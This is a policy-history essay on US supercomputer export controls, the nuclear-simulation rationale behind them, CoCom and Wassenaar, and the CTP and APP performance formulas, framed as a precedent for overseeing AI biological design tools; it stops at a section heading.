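# Supercomputer export controls and nuclear simulation as a precedent for monitoring computational weapons work

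## Why the United States controlled supercomputers

From the 1980s the United States required companies to obtain a government licence to export powerful computers to many countries. Officials gave several reasons, most prominently that a state with a fast enough machine might design a nuclear warhead, or improve one it already had, by simulating an explosion rather than setting one off. The computers were commercial products that weather services, oil companies and universities also used, and nothing in the hardware distinguished a machine for forecasting from a machine for weapons design.

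Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or propose proteins, genomes or other sequences. They now raise a similar problem, because a researcher and a weapons maker could use the same model on the same computers. The question is what the history of supercomputer controls shows about monitoring weapons work done on computers, and which of its methods would still work for biology.

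### The machines and the law

"Supercomputer" never had a fixed technical meaning. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study sponsored by the US Commerce and Defense departments, the word used to mean the most powerful systems of the day, which manufacturers built in small numbers and sold for tens of millions of dollars each. By the 1990s specialists preferred "high-performance computer" (HPC), which for export purposes meant any machine above a set performance level.

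A comparison with a new Los Alamos computer in *High-Performance Computing for National Security* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2002) suggests that the fastest machine of 1990 ran at about five billion operations per second. By 2004 an ordinary desktop was roughly as fast. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, put that year's new desktops at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit US rules then used to rate computers. The two measures differ in detail, but the gap they span is so large that this hardly matters.

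The United States controlled supercomputers with a legal tool that predated them, the dual-use export control, which requires a licence to export goods that have both civilian and military uses. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the American version to the early Cold War, when NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers and relied instead on better technology, which it had to keep from the other side. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the government could restrict goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. It could also restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, and it used that power against the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons.

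The Commerce Department ran the system and issued the licences. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State reviewed applications and advised on policy, according to *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. The Energy Department took part because it owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and knew how their designers used computers. Commerce could refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or limits on who could use it. The department still licenses computing exports. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended licensing to chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies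 from countries of concern.

The United States wrote separate rules for supercomputers because it could no longer control smaller machines. Until the mid-1980s, the government controlled nearly every computer that American firms sold to communist countries. Then manufacturers around the world began making personal computers by the million and selling them through more channels than any agency could watch. In January 1985, the Commerce Department decontrolled the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers still had few makers and few customers, so controlling them looked practicable.

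The White House explained the controls in June 1991 by calling supercomputers "of strategic concern, particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles" (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, 1991). President Bush told Congress the following year that codebreaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare also mattered. However, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the executive branch had worked out how particular countries might use the machines, and at what performance levels, only for nuclear weapons.

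### Simulation and the end of nuclear testing

A nuclear simulation is a computer program, called a code at weapons laboratories, that uses equations for the physical processes involved to calculate how a weapon would behave. The equations are approximations, so designers check and adjust the code against measurements from nuclear test explosions. If the code reproduces those results well, designers have some reason to trust it in untested cases.

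This dependence on data limits what a computer alone can do for a weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, that few countries have tested nuclear weapons, and that those countries guard their results closely. A state that has the data can use a fast computer to run fewer tests, or none, and so hide its progress from outsiders who watch for explosions. On that reasoning, an exported supercomputer was more useful to Russia or China, which had long records of testing, than to countries starting from nothing, though much of the public case for the controls concerned those countries.

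Simulation became more important after the United States ended its underground nuclear tests in 1992. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose parties agree not to carry out nuclear explosions. American designers could no longer ask for a test when they doubted a calculation, and the laboratories had to judge whether ageing warheads still worked without detonating one. To do this, the government relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines simulation with smaller laboratory experiments and the records of past tests.

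The Energy Department began the computing side of it in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) and bought a series of very large machines. The list below comes from a department press release that Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted in *DOE Supercomputing & Test Simulation Programme* (2000). The speed for ASCI Q is the one in the contract because the machine did not yet exist.

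| Machine | Laboratory | Maker | Speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | Intel | 3 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | SGI | 3 |
| Blue Pacific | Lawrence Livermore | IBM | 3 |
| ASCI White | Lawrence Livermore | IBM | 12 |
| ASCI Q | Los Alamos | Compaq | 30 |

The department wanted 100 trillion operations per second by 2004 because, Los Alamos explained, at least half of the designers and engineers with experience of underground testing would still be working then. The laboratory believed that only they could properly compare the new simulations with past results. In 2002 Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each announced a first three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon explosion, a calculation that ran for nearly 3,000 hours. Even with the country's most powerful computers, American scientists did not trust a simulation until people who had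 seen real tests had checked it.

Los Alamos also cited an expert estimate that maintaining the old stockpile would take 100,000 times as much computing power as designing new weapons had. Weapons laboratories buy enormous computers, but that does not mean a new nuclear state needs one. American officials first had to settle how much computing a weapons programme does need, and they argued about it for years.

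### CoCom, Japan and Wassenaar

If only the United States had required export licences, buyers would have gone to other suppliers. American officials therefore tried to bind the other producing countries to controls as well, and the arrangements they reached varied widely in how much power they gave the United States.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was formed in 1949 and eventually had 17 members, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. Its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies and China, and computers were on the list of dual-use industrial items. A government whose company wanted to sell an embargoed item asked for an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any one member could block another's sale.

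That veto was not legally binding. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter from a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an organisation with no treaty or power of enforcement, whose members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a paper from the early 1980s that the agency released in 2008, adds that CoCom depended on exporters to report their own sales, so an unscrupulous firm could leave sales out.

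In the early years, American aid gave allies some reason to comply with the embargo, because the Battle Act let Washington cut off aid to any ally that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never did so, and the aid shrank after 1955, which left the United States to rely on its own trade law. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States was the only CoCom member to control re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. They also describe how a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with controlled machine tools in the early 1980s, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The United States, not CoCom, imposed the trade sanctions that followed.

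The United States had a reputation as the strictest member of CoCom, but it also requested the most exceptions. In 1978 it accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that the committee approved. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the American lead in computers was a likely reason, since American firms were often the preferred or only supplier.

CoCom had another limit that mattered more for nuclear proliferation. It covered only communist destinations, which left out India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the early 1980s Japanese manufacturers could compete with American ones, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports to other countries as well. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article against looser rules, describes the aim as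 denying the machines to countries trying to build nuclear arsenals.

For seven years the arrangement operated without published rules. Goodman and colleagues report that the governments coordinated exports of a list of the ten or so fastest computers, and that Commerce informally settled the conditions of each sale with the few American manufacturers. The manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance figure, 195 MTOPS, and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. They also agreed to consult before every supercomputer export to a country of concern.

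The arrangement gave each government a warning of the other's sales and a chance to object, but neither could set the other's policy. When the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan would go no higher than 1,500, which became the common figure. The arrangement also did not cover the European firms that were about to enter the market. In 1991 Fitzwater could say only that the two governments hoped those firms' countries would cooperate.

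CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to control. They kept using its lists at home until its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia. Wassenaar is the weakest of these institutions. Under the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), the decision to allow or refuse an export is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves a sale another has refused within the previous three years must tell the rest within 60 days, by which time the computer may well have arrived.

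Wassenaar members decide by consensus which goods go on their common control lists, so a single government can hold up a change. In 1998 most members wanted to remove controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, and the United States objected. The Commerce Department's report on that year's controls, *High Performance Computers*, is inconsistent about whether Britain objected too. The United States could not, however, make any other member refuse a particular customer.

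The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, according to its *About Us* page, and its control lists still shape national law. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU's controls, partly to match what Wassenaar members had decided the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

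### The three premises

By 1995 the Cold War reasons for the policy had gone, computers were improving faster than the rules, and officials were about to reopen talks with Japan. The study by Goodman and colleagues was a contribution to that review. Its authors had about three months, and they began by asking what has to be true for a control on computers to make sense. They arrived at three premises:

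1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computing. Without it people cannot solve them, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
2. Some countries of national security concern have the scientific and military means to pursue these applications or similar ones.
3. High-performance computers have features that permit effective forms of control.

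Export controls on supercomputers are justified only if important weapons work needs the machines and a country of concern could use the results. Even a desirable policy will fail if the machines cannot be controlled, because buyers will get what they want through another channel at modest cost.

The authors also spelled out less obvious assumptions behind the premises. The claim about need rests on the assumption that raw computing speed matters most for the problem, and that a single number, applied to one computer at a time, can capture it. That assumption fits poorly with calculations that depend on moving data quickly between machines, and with groups of small computers working together. The claim about control rests on the assumption that countries of concern do not already have their own source outside the agreement.

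Goodman and colleagues thought there was a strong case that all three premises had held during the Cold War, but they were less sure about the 1990s. *Building on the Basics* found that some computers on the market could not be effectively controlled. Three years later, the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found plenty of uses that mattered to national security. But it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue successfully, and that would be badly hampered without computers that exporters could still keep from that country.

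## Deciding whether a weapons programme needs powerful computers

The first two Stanford premises concern the need for powerful computers and the ability to use them. The government had its best chance of proving both for nuclear weapons, because the Energy Department's own laboratories designed those weapons. Even so, officials and their critics argued for more than a decade about how much a foreign programme would gain from such computers.

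### The case for need and its critics

In 1986 the Energy Department set out its view in *The Need for Supercomputers in Nuclear Weapons Design*. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and campaigned against supercomputer sales, publicised the department's figures in two 1990 articles, one in the Washington Post and the other, *Designing the Third World Bomb*, in the Wisconsin Academy Review. Designers of a 1955 weapon needed about 180 physical tests to develop one of its non-nuclear parts. By 1990 designers needed fewer than five, because they could calculate most of the answers. The department also estimated that a team using 1940s calculators would take five years to do what a Cray, the leading American supercomputer, did in one second.

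To support this, the department used a Cray to recalculate the weapon design of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The project's scientists had needed a test to determine the weapon's explosive power, but the Cray calculated it correctly in twenty minutes.

However, the department already knew the right answer, and the people who wrote its software had decades of test results. A state without that experience might also get a result in twenty minutes, but it could not tell whether the result was right. American designers gained both faster computers and thirty-five years of experience between 1955 and 1990, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall from 180 tests to five. The department was also a large buyer of supercomputers, so it had a reason to stress how much its laboratories needed them.

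Jack Worlton, a computing consultant in Los Alamos, took the other side in a June 1990 technical report, *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. People who favoured the exports argued that a supercomputer could not be the key to becoming a nuclear power, because the United States built its first bombs before supercomputers existed. Goodman and colleagues agreed in 1995 that basic weapons design had never needed great computing power.

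Milhollin did not dispute this, writing in the Wisconsin Academy Review that the lack of a supercomputer would not stop a country from making its first atomic bomb. He claimed that a country with little money and few scientists could use a supercomputer to design more efficient warheads with very few tests, as well as the long-range missiles to carry them. By 1990, the serious disagreement was about the second and later generations of weapons and how far calculation could replace testing.

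Senator John Glenn, a leading supporter of strict controls, warned in 1989 that countries could acquire a nuclear arsenal "without having to take the step of actually exploding" a device (quoted in Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Glenn was right that the absence of explosions is weak evidence that a state has no nuclear weapons. But a state can build a simple, untested bomb without a supercomputer, and a state that wants an advanced weapon without testing it needs some other way to check its calculations.

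Critics of the exports also cited American practice. The Wisconsin Project's *Will U.S. Supercomputers Design Russian A-Bombs?* argued that the United States had always designed its nuclear weapons on the most powerful computers available. This is weaker evidence of need than it seems, because "supercomputer" meant one of the fastest machines of the day. Every generation of American designers could have had one, even when it was slower than a personal computer of the 1990s. The laboratories clearly valued speed and could pay for it, but their purchases do not show how much speed the work required.

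### Why test data came first

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risk of selling computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to countries including China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The Energy Department finished its study in June 1998, and GAO summarised it that September. The study found that how much a powerful computer affects a weapons programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the state has good, relevant test data.

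The data matter so much because designers have to validate a code by checking it against old tests. They simulate a device they exploded and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. If the two disagree, they look for the error, correct the code and try it on another test. A code deserves more trust as it passes more of these comparisons on different kinds of device, but that trust weakens as a new design differs more from the devices tested.

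A state with only one or two tests cannot do much of this. Its scientists can adjust a code until it reproduces a single result, but several wrong codes could reproduce that result and then give different predictions for the next design. More tests rule out more of the wrong codes.

Faster computers do not solve this problem. They let designers include more detail and more of the physical processes, and repeat a calculation many times while changing one uncertain value at a time. This produces a range of possible answers, but designers still need a measurement to determine which is closest to the truth.

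The American laboratories worked under the same constraint. In April 1998, Lawrence Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review, listed validation among the major challenges for the new stockpile codes.

### What the 1998 study found for each state

The Energy Department found that powerful computers hardly mattered for a new nuclear state. Such a state could probably produce only rudimentary weapons, and personal computers were adequate for those. This finding undercut much of the public case for the controls.

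India and Pakistan had both carried out underground nuclear tests only weeks earlier, in May 1998. The department thought the results might help them make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The tests had made machines in that range more useful to both countries than they had been in April, without either needing a new computer. New desktop computers passed 4,000 MTOPS within about six years.

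According to the study, powerful computers would have "the greatest potential impact on the Chinese nuclear program", especially if all nuclear testing were banned. China had signed the test ban treaty in 1996.

The department expected computers to contribute less to Russia's weapons programme, because Russia already had so much testing experience. Computers could still help Russian scientists to be confident that their existing warheads were reliable.

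Powerful computers were probably most useful to states that had test data but still had design questions to answer. This would explain why China stood to gain more than Russia, even though Russia had more test data. Russian designers had already settled many of their questions by testing. China had enough results to check its codes, at least for some types of weapon, but was still developing new warheads and could no longer test them if it kept to the treaty. A new nuclear state had many questions but no test data to check its codes against.

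The ranking matters for export policy because it separates the states that most worried the public from those that a computer would help most. It also suggests that a test ban and export controls on computers work together. The ban limits the test data a state can collect, which limits what it can do with its computers, but it also makes computers more valuable to states that had already tested.

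### Published performance levels

Officials needed numerical thresholds to write export rules. The most complete public figures came in 1999 from a House select committee, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, that investigated China's acquisition of American military technology. The committee concluded that nuclear warhead designers could use computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more, but did not need them. It thought that machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional models, and that complete three-dimensional models needed about one million MTOPS.

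A two-dimensional model assumes that an object is symmetrical, so that one slice can stand for the whole. A three-dimensional model drops that assumption and needs far more computation. If a modeller divides each side of the problem into 500 steps, a slice has 250,000 points to calculate and a full volume has 125 million, which is 500 times as many. The committee's two levels differ by a factor of 100 to 500, which roughly matches this simple estimate.

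The committee said a two-dimensional model would always leave some uncertainty, however fast the computer. Such a model might be enough for small changes to a design that a state had already tested. For large changes, or for a new warhead that the state did not intend to test, the committee thought designers needed a three-dimensional one.

These levels are uncertain. The committee said it was unclear how useful machines in the lower range were. It also said the required performance depended on how many tests a state had carried out for each class of warhead, and it could not say where China's needs fell. The one-million figure is better read as a starting point, because the Energy Department's target for 2004 was 100 trillion operations per second, roughly a hundred times higher. It still looks more solid than the lower figures, since the laboratories were then attempting such calculations.

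Other published figures differ. JINSA, a Washington advocacy group concerned with US security and Israel, objected to a later loosening of the rules, citing a joint study by the Commerce and Defense Departments. According to JINSA, the study found that computers between 10,457 and 21,125 MTOPS could simulate nuclear blasts. Such exact figures look like the official ratings of particular machines. If so, they correspond to computers that somebody had used, or had proposed to use, for such simulations.

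| Performance (MTOPS) | Use | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Simple designs by a new nuclear state | Energy Department study, 1998 |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | Better use of test results by India and Pakistan | Energy Department study, 1998 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | Two-dimensional models | Cox Committee, 1999 |
| 10,457 to 21,125 | Simulating nuclear blasts | Commerce and Defense study, as reported by JINSA |
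| About 1 million | Complete three-dimensional models | Cox Committee, 1999 |
| About 100 million | Maintaining the American stockpile without tests | Energy Department target for 2004 |

The last row converts operations per second directly into MTOPS, so its figure is approximate. The figures rise by a factor of up to 100,000 from the second row to the last. They do not all contradict one another, because they describe different states doing different work. But anyone who quoted one of them as the level that "nuclear weapons" require left out the most important information, which is the state and the work it applied to.

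In *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (Washington Post, 1998), Milhollin wrote that the Energy Department had found that China, India and Pakistan would need computers performing about four billion operations per second, or 4,000 MTOPS, to improve their bomb designs. GAO's account of the same study is weaker, saying that India and Pakistan "may now be able to make better use" of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Unless the study went further than GAO reported, Milhollin presented the top of a useful range as a requirement and extended it to China.

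### The least computer that would do

The important figure for export control is the minimum, the speed of the slowest machine on which a state could do the work effectively. If that machine is already on sale everywhere, denying a faster one does not prevent the work. Goodman and colleagues tried to establish minimums across American defence work, and their method shows why this is difficult. They asked the people who ran each application to name the smallest computer configuration they would need, then looked up its official rating in MTOPS.

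When people say how powerful a computer their work needs, their answer depends on what they are used to. An engineer who has always worked on a large machine may never have tried the job on a small one, and has little reason to try. The researchers also had a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, which they found less precise and consistent than they would have liked. They described hard data on the computers that applications require as inadequate and often non-existent.

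The Stanford researchers distinguished the minimum computing power a problem needs from the power of the computer that people actually use. The minimum for the same problem falls over time as programmers find better methods. Meanwhile, users move to faster machines as these become available and enlarge the problem to fill them, for instance by adding detail. Engineers designing the F-22 fighter, for example, used increasingly powerful computers, although the minimum for the design was low enough for machines that were not supercomputers. An official who infers need from use will therefore overstate the need, and by a growing margin. The Cox Committee reported that nearly 44 per cent of American defence applications were running below 7,000 MTOPS, but that figure still measures use rather than need.

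Money also affects how much computing power users report needing. A slow computer keeps expensive staff and facilities waiting, so a well-funded laboratory buys a fast one even if the slow one would eventually give the same answer. A poorer state, or one with lower-paid scientists, might accept the wait.

Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a deadline often sets the minimum computing power a task needs. A system that detects incoming missiles has seconds to produce a result, and a codebreaker may need to find a key within 24 hours. Warhead design has no natural deadline, so in principle a state willing to wait ten times as long can use a computer a tenth as fast, provided that the problem fits in the machine's memory.

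Some calculations, though, take too long on a slower computer. Wisconsin Academy Review cites a brochure from Technion, an Israeli technical university, according to which a Cray would do in one month calculations that then took eight years. The three-dimensional simulations that Los Alamos National Laboratory and Lawrence Livermore announced in 2002 ran for nearly 3,000 hours on one of the fastest computers in the world. On a machine one-hundredth as fast, the same calculation would take about 34 years. Work of this kind needed a powerful computer. The evidence of such a need was much weaker for computers of a few thousand MTOPS, the range disputed in the arguments about exports.

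American minimum computing requirements may not apply abroad. A foreign team with poorer software might need a more powerful computer than an American one for the same task. It might manage with a less powerful computer if it found a cleverer method, or accepted a less precise answer and a heavier weapon. The second Stanford study, in 1998, warned that foreign practice might have different computing requirements and that good information about it was hard to get.

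### Who would use the machines, and how

The second premise concerns particular countries. To benefit from a powerful computer, a state also needs scientists, software, data, and factories that can build what the scientists design. For example, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the ability to design an advanced fighter aircraft on a supercomputer is of little benefit to a country that cannot manufacture it.

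In a few cases there was evidence about whether a weapons programme needed powerful computers. Milhollin quotes a 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study, which found that scientists at Soreq, an Israeli nuclear laboratory, were developing the codes that would enable them to make hydrogen bombs, but did "not yet have the capability to carry out the necessary calculations". If that was right, Israel was close to the ideal case for export controls, because it had the expertise but was short of computing power. Milhollin also cites a 1988 congressional investigation, according to which two Israelis who had been refused access to Los Alamos reached one of its Cray computers through a technician's telephone line and used it to work on a weapon design. This suggests that they thought the computer was worth some risk, though it does not show that they needed it.

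Russia's two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas and Chelyabinsk, certainly had the expertise. They applied to buy three American computers, rated at 1,600, 1,800 and 4,500 million operations per second, for $7.9 million in total. An American official told the Wisconsin Project that these were faster and much more reliable than anything the Russians then had. The Clinton administration refused the sale in October 1996 after government experts warned that the machines could help improve Russia's arsenal without testing, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Less than two years later, the Energy Department ranked Russia below China in how much it stood to gain from such computers. The refusal was still reasonable, because the buyers were weapons laboratories and even a modest gain would have directly improved the arsenal.

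Even in 1998, officials had no such analysis of specific countries for missiles or for chemical, biological and conventional weapons. GAO found that the executive branch had loosened the controls in January 1996 without first carrying out a threat assessment of what countries of concern might do with the computers. The Defense Department objected that it had "considered" the risks in 1995. GAO asked for evidence but received no new documents, and defence officials had already told its auditors that nobody had assessed the military advantages particular countries might gain. When GAO reported, the Defense Department had not finished its half of the work the House committee had ordered.

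The Commerce Department defended the decision by arguing that the need for powerful computers was limited. It told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, that many security applications ran satisfactorily on machines too common to control, and that computers alone would not improve a country's military industry. When GAO asked for supporting research, Commerce cited only the 1995 Stanford study. GAO also noted that the Defense Department took a different view, describing high-performance computing in its list of militarily critical technologies as an enabling technology for modern warfare and as important for weapons of mass destruction.

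Commerce was probably right about first-generation nuclear weapons, since the Energy Department's study agreed with it. The Defense Department's description is true of the United States, which had the data and industry to exploit its computers, but India or Pakistan would not necessarily benefit in the same way. Both departments generalised, when they should have judged the need for powerful computers separately for each country and kind of weapon.

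Critics treated the missing assessment as a reason to restore the controls. Milhollin cited GAO's findings in the Washington Post when he called on the administration to tighten them immediately. But until the government worked out how China would use a 5,000 MTOPS computer, it could not show either that selling one was safe or that refusing to sell one would achieve anything.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also asked what would happen if the United States lifted export controls on computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS for the same group of countries. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (February 2000) discussed performance thresholds for weapons design software. It then assessed the available hardware, from desktop computers to the largest supercomputers, by its usefulness for weapons design and by whether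 exporters could still control it.

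## Measuring computing power and setting a threshold

A manufacturer with a foreign order and a government official need to reach the same answer about whether the computer requires a licence. To do this, they need an agreed way to measure computing power and a limit above which a licence is required, as well as studies of what weapons work requires.

### From named machines to a speed limit

While the United States and Japan still worked from their list of the fastest computers, Commerce informally applied the same controls to new models that exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) per second. A list of models is easy to use when a few companies each release a new machine every few years. But officials have to revise it for every new model, and a manufacturer cannot tell whether a computer it is still designing will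 be on it.

In 1988 Congress required Commerce to publish a definition of a supercomputer. That December the department proposed a limit of 160 megaflops, which was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, according to Goodman and colleagues. The Cray-1 dated from 1976, and manufacturers worried that the limit was too low. In January 1990 the department proposed three limits instead, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, each with its own level of security precautions, which depended mainly on the buyer's country. It also promised to review the definition every year.

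Megaflops were a poor unit for setting export thresholds because they leave out work on whole numbers, which codebreaking relies on, and don't account for the numbers' length. CoCom's older measure, the processing data rate, had become increasingly hard to use. In June 1990 its members replaced it with Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rates computers in MTOPS. Washington and Tokyo used the new measure for the 195 MTOPS limit they agreed on in 1991, and Commerce published the formula in February 1992.

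The new limit soon covered machines that few people would have called supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics shortly after his election, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was now building desktop workstations that exceeded it.

### The CTP formula

CoCom's members wanted a rating that officials could work out from a computer's hardware alone. Engineers usually compare computers by timing standard programs, called benchmarks. The results depend partly on software, so a manufacturer could push a computer over the limit just by improving its software. CoCom also wanted a single measure that would work for both a small office machine and a Cray.

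To calculate CTP, an exporter starts with the peak rate of each processor, in millions of operations per second. The exporter multiplies that rate by a factor for the length of the numbers involved, which is 1/3 plus the length in bits divided by 96. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, the usual length in scientific work, and two-thirds for 32-bit numbers. The result is the processor's theoretical performance, or TP. The exporter then combines the processors:

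CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ

TP₁ is the performance of the fastest processor and counts in full. The coefficients, C₂ and so on, reduce the contribution of the other processors, because processors that work together lose time exchanging data and waiting for one another. The coefficient was 0.75 for processors that shared one memory. For processors with separate memories it could be lower, depending on their number and the speed of the links between them.

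The first part of the calculation can be shown with a 1998 personal computer that had a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor, for which GAO gave a rating of 408.33 MTOPS. The processor could complete 350 million floating-point operations per second on 80-bit numbers. Multiplying 350 by the factor for 80 bits, which is 1/3 + 80/96, or 7/6, gives 408.33. By then, an ordinary office computer was rated at more than twice the 1991 limit for a supercomputer.

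A larger computer might have 16 processors that share a memory, each rated at 500 MTOPS. Its CTP would be 500 + (15 × 0.75 × 500), or 6,125. Under the rules of 1996, an American company could sell it to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, because the limit for such buyers was 7,000. If the buyer added four more processors of the same kind, the rating would rise to 7,625, over the limit. On many machines of the period, the buyer could do this by switching the computer off, inserting new processor boards and starting it again, and the manufacturer might never hear about it.

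The 0.75 rule does not reproduce every published rating. Goodman and colleagues give 1,437 MTOPS for a single processor of the Cray C90 and 21,125 for the 16-processor model, about 14.7 times as much, whereas the rule would give 12.25 times. CoCom's members revised the formula in 1993, so the two ratings may come from different versions.

### What the measures leave out

CTP was designed as a rough measure to help officials quickly pick out the sales that deserved a closer look, and Goodman and colleagues thought it did this about as well as any single number could. But officials also used it to describe the computing power that weapons work required, and it was much less suitable for that.

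Two computers with the same CTP can differ greatly in what they can do. For example, one may have too little memory to hold a problem. The researchers cite a NASA test in which slightly more than half of a standard set of scientific programs were too big for any of the workstations at one of its centres. CTP also gives little weight to the speed of the links between processors, which matters a great deal when each part of a calculation depends on its neighbours. It does not reflect how quickly a computer exchanges data with outside devices, or whether it can work inside a ship or an aircraft. Better software could also make up for a difference of tens of per cent in CTP.

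Goodman and colleagues suggested replacing the single limit with a profile of each important military application, listing how much memory, processing speed and communication the work needed. A computer would require a licence only if it met a profile closely enough, so one with a high CTP but too little memory might be exported without a licence. This would have matched the purpose of the controls better, but it needed detailed information about hundreds of applications, which the government did not have.

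In 2006 Commerce replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which is a simpler sum:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, as Cray's machines did, and 0.3 for any other processor. Vector processors get the higher weight because they usually came closer to their peak speed on scientific problems. The result is in weighted teraflops. A thousand non-vector processors that each perform 10 billion operations per second have a combined peak of 10 teraflops and an APP of 3. A thousand vector processors of the same speed have an APP of 9.

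APP has most of the same gaps as CTP, including leaving out memory and the links between processors. It also drops the discount for extra processors, so a computer with ten times as many processors gets ten times the rating, even if it solves few problems ten times as fast. APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. That is reasonable for physical simulation, which often needs the precision, but developers train most AI models with shorter numbers, so APP is a poor guide to how useful a computer is for AI.

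### The lower bound: what nobody can control

Neither formula determines where a government should set the limit. Until 1995, officials mostly negotiated it under pressure from manufacturers whose products had reached the old limit. Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that others could check and repeat. They looked for a range of acceptable thresholds by working out its lower and upper ends separately.

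The lower end is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control. The researchers called a computer uncontrollable when governments and manufacturers could not regulate its export and use with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money. They accepted that "tolerable" was partly a matter of opinion, and they named six factors that made some computers harder to control than others.

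| Factor | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Size | A small computer is easy to move and needs no special room or cooling |
| Age | Owners replace and resell older machines, and manufacturers lose track of them |
| Scalability | A buyer can add processors without the manufacturer's help |
| Number in use | A company can keep track of a dozen machines, but not tens of thousands |
| Dealers | When other firms resell the machines, no single company follows them from factory to user |
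| Price of the smallest model | A cheap starting model attracts far more buyers |

GAO's summary of the list has computer power in place of age.

The Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge is an example of how these factors combine. In March 1994 it cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. A buyer could start with the two-processor version, which was below the limit, and add processors later. The company had sold several thousand Challenge-series cabinets, many through other firms. It was confident that it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each now contained.

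Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed, so they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The choice of limit depends on the assumption that a model becomes uncontrollable after two years. The researchers noted that manufacturers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation model's sales within two years, so some models might be uncontrollable after only one. In that case, a limit of 5,000 MTOPS would already have been nearly useless by 1996.

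They also checked what countries of concern could build themselves, because the lower bound is the higher of the two figures. In 1992 India built a 64-processor computer with a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second, and China finished a 400-megaflop machine. Both were slower than the best American computers that anyone could buy, and the Indian machine used Western processors. By 1995 the easiest way for these countries to get a fast computer was to buy a Western one.

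A limit below the lower bound would burden manufacturers with pointless paperwork, and Goodman and colleagues worried that it would also damage the credibility of controls that could still work.

### The upper bound: the least demanding important use

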